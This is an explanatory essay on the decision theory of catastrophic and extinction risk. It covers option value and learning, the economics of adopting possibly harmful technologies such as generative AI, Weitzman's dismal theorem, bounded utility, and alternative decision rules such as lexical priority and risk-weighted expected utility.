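Better information has two opposing effects on how much society consumes now. It lets society consume more on average in the second period, so there is less need to hold back now. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect, and its strength depends on absolute risk aversion, A. But society will also consume more if the news is good and less if it is bad, which makes second-period welfare more variable. A prudent society prepares for this by holding back now. The strength of this precautionary effect depends on absolute prudence, P.

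In their numerical example, x is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.15, and utility is logarithmic in the total of 100 plus consumption after damage. If a society consumes nothing early and expects no news, this total will be 116.7 or 87.5, with an average of 102.1. If it expects news that will shift the odds to 60–40 in one direction or the other, the total will be 140, 105, 93.3 or 70, with an average of 106.2. The news raises the average but lowers the worst result, and these effects cancel exactly, so an extra unit left for later has the same expected marginal utility in both cases.

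The precautionary effect is stronger only if P is more than 2A. With CRRA utility, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition is γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Solving the numerical example for the best level of early consumption gives the same pattern.

| γ | Early consumption if society expects no news | Early consumption if news will shift the odds to 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
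| 2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

A higher γ still means more prevention overall, since early consumption falls from row to row in both columns. But the response to the prospect of learning changes with γ, and at γ = 2 a society that expects to know more later does less prevention now. The constant for being alive makes no difference, because A and P depend only on the derivatives of utility.

The condition is exact for CRRA utility and the wider family in which 1/A changes linearly with consumption. For other utility functions, Gollier and colleagues show that it holds if the risk is small or the damage can take only two values. Outside these cases, more information may increase or reduce prevention, depending on the details of the risk.

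In the example so far, society could choose a negative c₂, which means removing the toxic substance. If removal is impossible, consuming less early has the extra benefit of keeping options open. At γ = 0.5, early consumption then falls from 10 to less than 2 as the news becomes more informative. At γ = 1, it also falls once the news is informative enough. At γ = 2, the two reasons conflict, so early consumption may rise or fall.

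*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper by other economists, is consistent with this. It concludes that irreversibility justifies caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is low, which under CRRA means a high γ. So the high γ that makes Jones's planner reject a gamble on extinction can also lead a planner to postpone some prevention because better information is coming.

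Prevention can be irreversible too. The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out that if a society builds pollution-control equipment and then learns that the pollution does little damage, it cannot quickly recover its investment. The value of flexibility is then a reason to delay building, so the more cautious choice depends on which mistake is harder to undo.

### Adopting a technology that may prove harmful

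In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply option value to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, a risk-neutral planner decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors can return to the old technology, but others cannot and suffer the damage permanently.

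The planner starts with a 20% probability that a disaster will happen at some point. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, so each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that the technology is safe. After 40 such years, the probability has fallen to about 3%.

Suppose that damage in a sector after a disaster is h times its output. If the new technology has no built-in advantage in any sector, the planner should adopt it when

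N − O > p·λ·η · [O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)·N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. p is the believed probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its arrival rate if it is coming, η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the chance of a disaster this year that leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by the cost of being stuck.

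In their illustration, h ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The planner adopts the new technology first in the sectors where it would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

In their model, a technology whose productivity grows faster should spread more slowly, partly because the damage is proportional to productivity and so grows faster too. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it, while being stuck with a harmful technology loses far more. This result requires the damage to exceed the technology's output. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

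The illustration is sensitive to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman set it at 4%, barely above the faster growth rate of 3.8%, so damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today. If we raise the discount rate alone to 5%, full adoption takes about 36 years with slower growth and 32 years with faster growth. Adoption is still gradual, but faster growth no longer has the surprising effect of delaying full adoption. Even at 4%, faster growth does not delay the start of adoption, since the first sectors adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18.

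Private firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology would adopt it too early, and they might start in the wrong sectors. For example, a technology that spreads disinformation could be very profitable for social media platforms but very harmful to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator could improve on this outcome by keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it seems reasonably safe.

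The model measures damage in lost output, so it does not directly represent extinction. But it shows that even a risk-neutral planner (γ = 0) may take decades to adopt a promising technology. Slow release alone is therefore no evidence that a developer is risk averse.

### When waiting does not help

Waiting has value only because it allows time to learn. In the worked example, acting now is worth 45, but acting one period later without learning anything is worth only 42.75. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use might instead help society learn about misuse, or might increase the risk.

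If people can learn only by using a technology, a small trial may be the best choice. Suppose the person in the worked example can carry out one hundredth of the action now and find out whether the rest is safe. This option is worth about 89.8, almost as much as waiting for free information. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* makes a similar case for small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. But a trial only works if a small version of the action causes a small version of the harm. It gives little protection against a danger that appears only at full scale, and nobody could learn from a trial that caused extinction.

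Waiting is also pointless if the danger will arrive anyway. Suppose that in the bad case the loss of 1,000 occurs whatever the person does. Acting now is still worth 45, but waiting is worth only about 40, because it delays the gain without preventing the loss. A rival who is ready to act can remove the value of waiting in much the same way, as Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues about the race to build advanced AI.

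Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, as it may in Jones's second model, then in each year of delay about 0.5% of the population die who would otherwise have survived. For a planner who counts only people alive now and ignores any gain in consumption, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least half a percentage point.

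### Taking the same risk many times

A person who takes a 1% risk of death once has a 99% chance of surviving. If they take it 100 times, their chance of surviving falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Johanna Thoma points out that good and bad luck mostly cancel over a lifetime, but this doesn't apply to a risk of death, because someone who has died can have no later good luck to offset the loss.

Even a risk-neutral player should therefore be careful early in a long game. Suppose each round pays 10, ruin ends the game, and there is no discounting. With 100 rounds left, a 1% chance of ruin lowers the player's expected winnings by about 10, so the player should take it only if it roughly doubles the pay for that round. With ten rounds left, the same chance lowers expected winnings by only about 1. The player takes more risks towards the end because there is less left to lose, even though their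 attitude to risk stays the same.

Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argues more radically that repetition, rather than declining marginal utility, explains caution about money. He considers a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

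After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,150 on average, but half of them have 52 cents or less. Only about 14% finish with more than $100. The average is high because of a few very lucky players.

Peters argues that the mistake is to assume that wealth is ergodic, meaning that its average over time for one person equals its average across all possible outcomes. A person lives through only one sequence of tosses and doesn't receive the winnings from sequences that didn't happen. Peters therefore proposes maximising the growth rate of wealth over time. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, this gives the same choices as Bernoulli's logarithm. When they are fixed sums, it gives the same choices as a straight utility curve. The same person can therefore look risk-averse in one setting and risk-neutral in the other without any change in their psychology.

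Peters cites an experiment by neuroscientists in Copenhagen. They gave participants about $150 and asked them to make 312 choices between gambles for fixed sums and 312 between gambles for fixed shares of their wealth. Participants were more cautious when the stakes were shares of wealth, as Peters's theory predicts.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. It applies to a single choice, and nobody has to receive the average for it to be a sensible guide. They also doubt that the experiment isolates the effect of growth. Only ten of the 312 rounds in each part counted towards the payment, and participants had to judge compound returns that were very hard to calculate. People tend to be more cautious when they don't know the odds, which could explain the result.

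Doctor and colleagues' best argument is an example in which the growth rule leads to a terrible choice. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves them with less than a cent. The second has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying their wealth by ten, and otherwise reduces it to practically nothing. More than 99.9% of the time, the second process leaves them with $10 million, yet the first has the higher average growth rate. Doctor and colleagues add that people spend money throughout their lives, so they care about more than growth in final wealth.

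Peters gives investors who repeatedly stake a large share of their wealth a good reason to consider more than the average result. But his argument doesn't replace utility, because someone who valued every dollar equally could reasonably accept a 14% chance of finishing ahead in return for the enormous average gain. A person who rejects the bet must care more about the typical result than about the average.

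The growth rule also works poorly for extinction risks. Any chance of losing everything makes the growth rate minus infinity, so the rule rejects even the smallest risk of ruin, as logarithmic utility does when death counts as zero consumption.

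## Representing extinction within expected utility

Expected utility theory doesn't allow a utility of minus infinity for extinction or any other outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, and one of those axioms, continuity, rules out infinite values.

### The continuity axiom

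If outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that, for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, B is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance p of C and a chance 1 − p of A.

The continuity axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People's choices can fit this axiom even when A is having $10 more, B is staying as you are, and C is being killed, although it sounds wrong in that case and harmless for sums of money. People drive across town to save $10. If the drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal crash, they have accepted that gamble. The same people would refuse to play Russian roulette for $10, with its one-in-six chance of death. Somewhere between those two risks, the $10 is only just worth it.

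If that risk is one in a million, we can set u(B) at 0 and u(A) at 1 and solve for the utility of death:

(1 − p)·u(A) + p·u(C) = u(B), so u(C) = −(1 − p)/p = −999,999

Death is then finitely bad, about a million times as bad as $10 is good. Many drivers don't think about the risk at all, but few would cancel the trip if someone told them the figure.

Giving extinction a utility of minus infinity would also make it impossible to compare extinction risks. A plan with a 1% risk of extinction and a plan with a 50% risk would both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory couldn't prefer the first. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, give the equivalent argument for infinitely good prospects. Any chance of such a prospect, however small, would outweigh every finite advantage, which violates the continuity axiom. People can consistently rank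 plans by extinction risk first and use everything else to break ties, but they then need a decision rule without that axiom.

Societies seem to accept finite values too. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If extinction were infinitely bad, we should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic. So extinction gets a finite utility, but it is hard to choose one. Choices about driving help only a little, because a driver risks one life, not everyone's.

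### Weitzman's dismal theorem

CRRA utility assigns minus infinity to zero consumption when γ is 1 or more. Economists could usually ignore this because their models gave zero consumption no probability. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that infinities can appear even if consumption never reaches zero.

His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 now and c later. Leaving impatience aside, the amount of consumption people would give up today for one more sure unit in the future is the expected marginal utility of future consumption, E[c^(−γ)].

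Suppose first that the logarithm of c follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Then

E[c^(−γ)] = exp(−γμ + ½γ²s²)

With γ = 2 and μ = 0, this price is 7.4 when s = 1, about 3,000 when s = 2, and about 66 million when s = 3. The price rises quickly with s, but all three values are finite.

In practice nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from past experience. Weitzman assumes they have n observations and a prior belief in which the plausibility of s is proportional to s^(−k). After the observations, the plausibility of very large values of s is proportional to s^(−(n+k)). Averaging over the possible values of s turns the bell curve for ln c into a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

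We find the price by averaging it over all possible values of s. If n + k is 20, doubling s from 5 to 10 makes it about a million times less plausible but multiplies the price by about 10⁶⁵. This mismatch grows as s increases, so the average is infinite for any γ above zero. More data makes very large values of s less plausible, but no finite number of observations makes the average finite.

Read literally, this means that people should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst futures. Weitzman doesn't recommend that, and instead puts a floor under consumption. He links the floor to the value of a statistical life, using the same formula that connects the zero point with v in the growth models. At γ = 2, the floor is about 1% of current consumption if survival is worth 100 times current consumption, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times. Strictly, the "dismal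 theorem" is that the price rises without limit as the value of survival does.

Weitzman concludes more broadly that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to learn their probabilities from experience, so an analysis that cuts off the worst outcomes may omit what matters most. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the details of his model.

### Replies to the theorem

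Nordhaus replies that a fat tail isn't enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. He calculates that when the chance of consumption falling below 1/x of its present level shrinks in proportion to x^(−a), expected marginal utility is finite if a is greater than γ. For example, if γ is 2, it is finite when a is 2.5 but not when a is 1.5. Weitzman gets an infinite result at every γ because in his model the fat tail is in the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme poverty much more likely.

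Other critics, including John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, point out that an infinite price for the first unit doesn't mean people should give up everything. Suppose people could put 5% of today's consumption into a store that was certain to survive. Future consumption could then never fall below 5% of today's level. At γ = 2, the marginal utility of another unit would be at most 400, so people would store only part of their consumption.

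Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that any such store exists, because cutting emissions makes terrible outcomes less likely without guaranteeing anyone a minimum income. If catastrophe remains likely enough whatever people do, the infinity returns. He finds the objections to Weitzman's utility function more convincing, because they hold even if the tail is fat.

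Pindyck (2010) makes an objection of this kind in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. He agrees that another unit of consumption is worth a great deal to people who have almost nothing, but argues that its value is not infinite. He compares two distributions for warming this century, T, in degrees Celsius. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5 degrees, but the chance of at least 20 degrees is 1.7% in the fat-tailed distribution and 0.0045% in the thin-tailed one. Consumption is 1/(1 + T) of what it would be without warming. At γ = 2, expected marginal utility is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one.

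Pindyck then assumes that marginal utility stops rising once consumption is low enough. The figures below come from his model, combined with Weitzman's link between the consumption floor and the value of survival. The first row uses v = 6, from Jones's growth models, and the fourth uses v = 47,000, the value implied by Growiec and Prettner's tables.

| Value of survival, in multiples of current consumption | Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
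|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/7 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 999 | 1/1,000 | 13.0 | 298 |
| 47,000 | 1/47,001 | 13.0 | 3,905 |
| No limit | None | 13.0 | Infinite |

In the first row, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher figure, as Pindyck says it can, because it makes moderate warming of two or three degrees more likely and the extreme cases add little when the limit on marginal utility is low.

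Weitzman had expected this reply. He wrote that imposing a limit easily removes the infinity, but that the answer then depends on a limit nobody really understands. The fat-tail column supports him, since the answer there ranges from 9 to almost 4,000. Pindyck is right that the infinity comes from the utility function, but the policy still depends on which finite number we choose to replace it.

The theorem fits extreme poverty better than extinction, because extinction leaves no one to use another unit of consumption. As with irreplaceable losses, how much it is worth paying to reduce the risk depends on the level of utility as well as on marginal utility. A planner could therefore put a modest limit on marginal utility in a famine and still consider extinction enormously bad.

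### Tyranny or negligence

Arrow and Priebsch see two ways to keep expected utility consistent. One is to exclude gambles with infinite expected utility, which means excluding many fat-tailed distributions. The other, which they choose, is to use a utility function that is bounded above and below. They also note that Leonard Savage's axioms, another standard foundation for expected utility, imply bounded utility.

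No CRRA function is bounded on both sides. If γ is below 1, utility has no ceiling, and if γ is above 1, it has no floor. At γ = 1 it has neither. A function with both needs a relative risk aversion of at most 1 near zero consumption and at least 1 at very high consumption. A simple example is

u(c) = c / (b + c)

which stays between 0 and 1 for any positive b. If b is 1 and today's consumption is also 1, relative risk aversion rises from 0.18 at a tenth of today's consumption to 1.82 at ten times today's.

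This function gives finite answers for every gamble, but those answers may not be good. With b at 1, a dollar is worth only four times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's average income, which is hard to believe. With b at 0.01, it is worth about 10,000 times as much. Millner tried a related family of functions with a fat-tailed risk and found that changing one parameter could change the price of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. But the parameter made little difference over part of its range, so he thinks reasonable choices can give stable answers.

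Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, argue that choosing a utility function poses a dilemma. At plausible levels of risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate a decision even when its probability is negligible, which they call tyranny. At low levels, the catastrophe stops affecting the decision as its probability goes to zero, which they call negligence. They consider both ethically unacceptable.

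Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that consumption falls to a trillionth of its present level. At γ = 2, people should give up 99.9% of their consumption to remove the risk. At γ = 0.5, they should give up two billionths of it, or less than a hundredth of a cent for someone who consumes $40,000 a year.

The dilemma is less serious if extinction has its own value instead of counting as very low consumption. With Jones's constant for being alive, people should give up a fraction of about p·v of their consumption to remove a very small risk p, whatever γ is. For a one-in-a-billion risk, this is six billionths if v is 6 and about 0.005% if v is 47,000. Buchholz and Schymura would still call this negligence, because the amount goes to zero as p does. But this is true for any finite value, and it is hard to see why a danger should still affect decisions as it becomes practically impossible.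 The complaint is stronger if a planner ignores a small but real risk, which would mean that the loss assigned to extinction is too small.

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*, generalizes the charge of negligence. She shows that with bounded utility, if one plan is better than another, changing what happens in a sufficiently improbable event can't reverse the ranking. Millner concludes from this that bounding utility entirely removes the dismal theorem as a problem for choosing policies.

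That goes too far, because how improbable the event must be depends on the bounds. Suppose the best and worst outcomes are a million points apart and one plan is better than another by one point. Changing what happens in an event with a probability below one in two million can't reverse the ranking. But an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of the worst outcome could lower the better plan's expected utility by up to 1,000 points, which is easily enough to reverse it. If the worst outcome is bad enough, a planner can safely ignore only very improbable events.

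Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) claim that using expected values leads to taking no action against an asteroid that could cause human extinction. This again depends on the value assigned to extinction. Richard Posner's figure of $336 quadrillion for the people alive in 2100 would justify spending up to $3.4 billion to remove a one-in-100-million risk. Heavy discounting of the distant future could shrink that sum to almost nothing, but that would be due to the discount rate, not the use of expected values.

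### Tiny chances of enormous value

Unbounded utility also causes trouble with very good outcomes. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds half a ducat to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer wrote that no reasonable man would pay 20 ducats to play.

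Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function solves this version of the problem. Under it, the game is worth 2 ducats to a player who owns nothing else. But if the prizes grow so fast that their utility doubles at each step, rather than their value in ducats, the expected utility is infinite. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that such a game exists for every unbounded utility function.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a similar problem that needs no infinite expectations. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. She accepts, and he keeps offering to multiply the years by ten for another 0.1% cut in her chances. Each trade seems very good. After 50,000 trades, her ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so she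 will almost certainly die that night.

If she values every year equally, each trade multiplies her expected utility by 9.99, so she should make them all. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude reckless. A timid person reaches a point at which no prize, however large, can compensate for a slightly lower chance of success. The only other option is to deny that if one ticket is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. An expected-utility maximiser must accept that principle, so she is either reckless or timid. The woman is reckless if her utility is unbounded and the prizes grow fast enough, and timid if her utility is bounded.

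The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless view, which he calls fanaticism. On this view, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so good that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit. He accepts that this sounds absurd but argues that rejecting it has stranger consequences.

### What a bound on the future costs

To see what a bound does to choices about extinction, let x be the number of future generations, each as large and as happy as today's. A planner with unbounded, linear utility values the future at x. A planner with a bound of 100 might value it at

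u(x) = 100x / (100 + x)

One generation is worth 0.99 to this planner, 10,000 generations are worth 99, and no future is worth as much as 100.

Suppose a planner can have one more generation for certain, followed by extinction, or a 0.9% chance of a million generations, with immediate extinction otherwise. The gamble offers 9,000 generations on average, and the linear planner takes it. The bounded planner refuses, and would still refuse if the prize were 10⁵⁰ generations, because a 0.9% chance of any prize is worth less than 0.9, which is below the value of the certain generation. The bound keeps the planner from risking extinction for a small chance of a vast future, much as the ceiling on utility limits the gamble on infinite consumption in Jones's model.

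The same ceiling limits how much the bounded planner will do to protect the future. If humanity would otherwise last 10,000 generations, a 1% risk of immediate extinction lowers expected value by 100 generations for the linear planner. For the bounded planner, it lowers expected value by 0.99, the value of one generation on its own. If humanity would otherwise last ten million generations, the linear planner's loss rises to 100,000, while the bounded planner's stays at about 1. A large enough benefit to people alive today, if the bounded planner counts it separately, could therefore outweigh the 1% risk however long the future might be.

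So a bound on utility makes the planner more cautious about risking a good future for a better one, but less willing to make sacrifices to preserve a very long one. With ten million generations assured, the bounded planner would refuse a one-in-50,000 risk of losing them, however long a future it was offered in return. Many people would agree at first, but might change their minds when they considered how small the risk was and how much longer the future could be.

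Wilkinson also objects that if utility is bounded in the total number of good lives ever lived, the value of future lives depends on how many came before them. Suppose past people amount to 15 generations of today's size. The planner should then prefer one more generation for certain to a 0.7% chance of a million more. If archaeologists discovered that there had really been 100 past generations, the planner should switch to the gamble, although nothing about the future had changed. A planner could avoid this by counting only future lives, but would then have to explain why the bound resets with each new decision.

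Wilkinson's own position has a problem involving the continuity axiom. He relies only on finite prizes, and every gamble over a finite list of such prizes satisfies the axiom. But if utility has no upper limit, a St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible prizes, can have infinite expected utility even though each prize is finite. Any chance of playing it would then be worth more than any finite good, including the survival of humanity.

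## Decision rules that give catastrophe special weight

We can compare the alternatives to expected utility by applying each of them to the same case. A project has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction and will otherwise bring a large gain. Refusing it leaves the world as it is, and we can assume at first that the world faces no other extinction risk. Let refusing have a utility of 0, the gain a utility of G, and extinction a utility of −L. An expected-utility maximiser goes ahead if

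0.999·G − 0.001·L > 0

The break-even ratio of L to G is therefore 999, so the planner accepts the project if extinction is less than 999 times as bad as the gain is good. Suppose the gain would double the welfare of everyone alive today and do nothing for later generations. A planner who counts only people alive today puts the ratio at 1 and accepts, while one who also counts 10,000 future generations, each as large and happy as ours, puts it at about 10,000 and refuses. But under expected utility, a large enough gain always justifies the risk, and some people think no gain can justify it.

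### Avoiding extinction first

Ranking plans by their risk of catastrophe, and using everything else only to break ties, is called lexical priority. The philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have used this idea to make precaution precise. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out their rule with two utility functions. The function u₁ is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, while u₂ measures ordinary costs and benefits. The planner chooses B over A if

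EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A)

Here EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, so it is −0.001 for the project and 0 for refusing. The planner therefore refuses the project, no matter how large the gain. The rule satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility except continuity.

The same rule can require a risky project. Suppose the world already faces a 0.5% risk of extinction from pandemics, and the project would lower that to 0.3% but add its own 0.1% risk. The total would be about 0.4%, which is less than 0.5%, so the planner must go ahead even if the project would make everyone permanently poor.

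The main objection to lexical priorities is that any difference in the probability of extinction, however small, decides the choice. Before CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Courts dismissed lawsuits against the project. Stefánsson thinks they were right, but doubts anyone could be completely certain that Rössler was wrong. If Rössler's argument raised the probability of extinction at all, a planner with lexical priorities would have had to cancel the experiment, whatever physicists might learn from it.

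*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) shows why the obvious remedy, ignoring risks below some threshold, is awkward. Suppose the threshold is 0.15% and two independent projects each have a 0.1% risk of extinction and a very large gain. The planner may accept either one, whether or not the other goes ahead, but may not accept both, because together they carry a risk of almost 0.2%. This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The planner could treat the two projects as a single policy, but would then have to remember every past risk and foresee every future one.

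A sharp threshold also keeps the original problem, because one more dissenting scientist could push an estimate from just below the threshold to just above it. If the threshold is vague instead, Stefánsson shows that the planner's preferences can form a cycle. For example, God might offer a government a richer economy in return for a chance of extinction that is clearly small enough to ignore, then repeatedly offer a little more money for a tiny additional chance. No single step seems to cross the vague threshold, so the government prefers each offer to the one before. But the last offer carries a risk that is clearly too large, so the government prefers the first offer to the last. It could avoid the cycle by refusing to choose when the threshold is unclear, but it might then have no permissible option.

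Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule on practical grounds. When nobody can estimate probabilities and utilities precisely, a rule that only compares the options' chances of catastrophe may lead to better decisions than a calculation based on guesses. Stefánsson accepts this, though he finds it very hard to believe that value really has a lexical structure. The defence is convincing when one plan is clearly much more dangerous than another, but it doesn't help when the difference rests on one scientist's doubtful argument, because the rule then depends on the kind of fine comparison that nobody can make.

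### Chichilnisky's second term

To correct what she sees as expected utility's neglect of rare events, Chichilnisky replaces the usual axioms with three of her own in *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*. A ranking must be linear and continuous in the utilities of the outcomes. It must be sensitive to rare events, and it must be sensitive to frequent ones. She proves that any ranking with these properties has the form

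W = λ·E[u] + (1 − λ)·Φ(u), with λ strictly between 0 and 1

The first term is expected utility. To see what the second does, suppose we number the possible states of the world 1, 2, 3, without end, in order of how dangerous the new technology turns out to be. Their probabilities must shrink towards zero along the list. In Chichilnisky's simplest example, Φ is the level that utility approaches far along this list. It gives no weight to any finite part of the list, however probable.

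For the project, the result depends on which states bring extinction. Suppose λ is 0.99 and extinction happens in every state beyond a certain point, with a combined probability of 0.1%. Then Φ is −L, and the break-even ratio falls from 999 to 90. If extinction instead happens only in state 40, which has a probability of 0.1%, then Φ is G, because all the later states bring the gain. The ratio rises to about 1,009, so the planner is slightly less cautious than an expected-utility maximiser. The second term gives weight to whatever happens at the far end of the list, so it gives extra weight to an improbable disaster only if the disaster happens there.

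This extra weight also hardly depends on the size of the risk. If safety work cut the combined probability of the extinction states from 0.1% to one in a trillion, the break-even ratio would rise only from 90 to 99. A planner who follows the formula therefore gains little from making extinction less likely unless the work rules it out.

Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010), in *Asteroids*, apply the approach to an asteroid impact that would cause human extinction and happens about once in 100 million years. Using standard methods, they put the present value of the loss at between $4 million and about $500 million, depending on the discount rate. They then value extinction at $600 trillion and give it a weight of one in 100,000, which adds $6 billion regardless of how likely the impact is.

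They conclude that spending on asteroid defence should be about a tenth of spending on climate change. That does not follow from their numbers, because they put the cost of climate change at $66 trillion, which is 11,000 times their figure for asteroids. They acknowledge that the weight is somewhat subjective. A weight of one half would raise the value of preventing an impact to $300 trillion, and they concede that spending that much would leave no resources for anything else.

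Chichilnisky and Eisenberger defend the approach by citing a proof that their criterion is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a limit on the losses from a catastrophe. Planners often think this way. Chichilnisky's example is an electricity company that wants to deliver as much power as possible while keeping the probability of a blackout low. But if the company subtracts a penalty proportional to that probability, it is still maximising expected utility, with the penalty included in the utility of a blackout. Buchholz and Schymura warn that most alternatives to expected utility may worsen the "tyranny" of negligible risks, because they are meant to give catastrophes more attention. Chichilnisky leaves open how to define risk aversion for her rankings, since the curvature of the utility function u no longer captures all of a planner's caution.

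### Weighting the worst case

Under Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, with the weight p², the project is worth

−L + 0.999²·(G + L) = 0.998·G − 0.002·L

The 0.1% chance of extinction counts as 0.1999%. This halves the break-even ratio to about 499, which makes the planner more cautious but far from absolutely cautious. With a weight of p^k, extinction counts for roughly k times its probability when k is small. To give extinction half the total weight, k would have to be about 693, and someone with that k would consider a 50% chance of $100 practically worthless.

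Other risk functions can give the worst case much more weight. Suppose r(p) is 0.9p for probabilities up to 99.9% and then climbs steeply to 1. A 0.1% chance of extinction then gets a weight of about 10%, and the break-even ratio is only 8.9. With linear utility for money, the same person would value an even chance of $100 at $45, which is only mildly risk-averse, but would also pay about $10 to remove a 0.1% chance of losing $100. The weight of an outcome depends on its probability and rank, not on how terrible it is, so the risk function can't single out extinction for special caution.

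### When the worst outcome is not extinction

A risk-weighting planner may prefer extinction if some possible futures are worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies Buchak's rule to longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long, good future. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, support a charity that makes extinction less likely, or support one that works towards a painless end to humanity. Each charity would change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. He measures utility in years of extraordinarily happy life.

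| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Preventing extinction makes every other future more likely, in proportion to its existing probability. Under expected utility, this is worth about a billion happy years, since a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one. With the weight p^1.5, however, the ranking reverses, so the donor should support painless extinction, and doing nothing is better than preventing extinction. The donor's risk aversion is fairly moderate, since they would value an even chance of $100 at about $35.

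The reversal comes more from the reduced weight on happiness than from the extra weight on misery. The miserable future counts for 1.5 times its probability, but the happy one counts for only 1/316 of its probability because it is an unlikely best case. Pettigrew varies the probability of extinction and finds that the ranking doesn't change, but the probability of a long happy future matters much more. If we keep his odds of 100 to 1 between happiness and misery, the argument works at k = 1.5 only if a long happy future has a probability below about one in 10,000. At k = 2, the limit is about one in 100. Anyone who thinks such a future has a one-in-ten chance would therefore want to prevent extinction at either value of k.

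The ranking also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future about three times as good, the ranking would change back at k = 1.5. At k = 1.6, that future would have to be about nine times as good for the ranking to change back.

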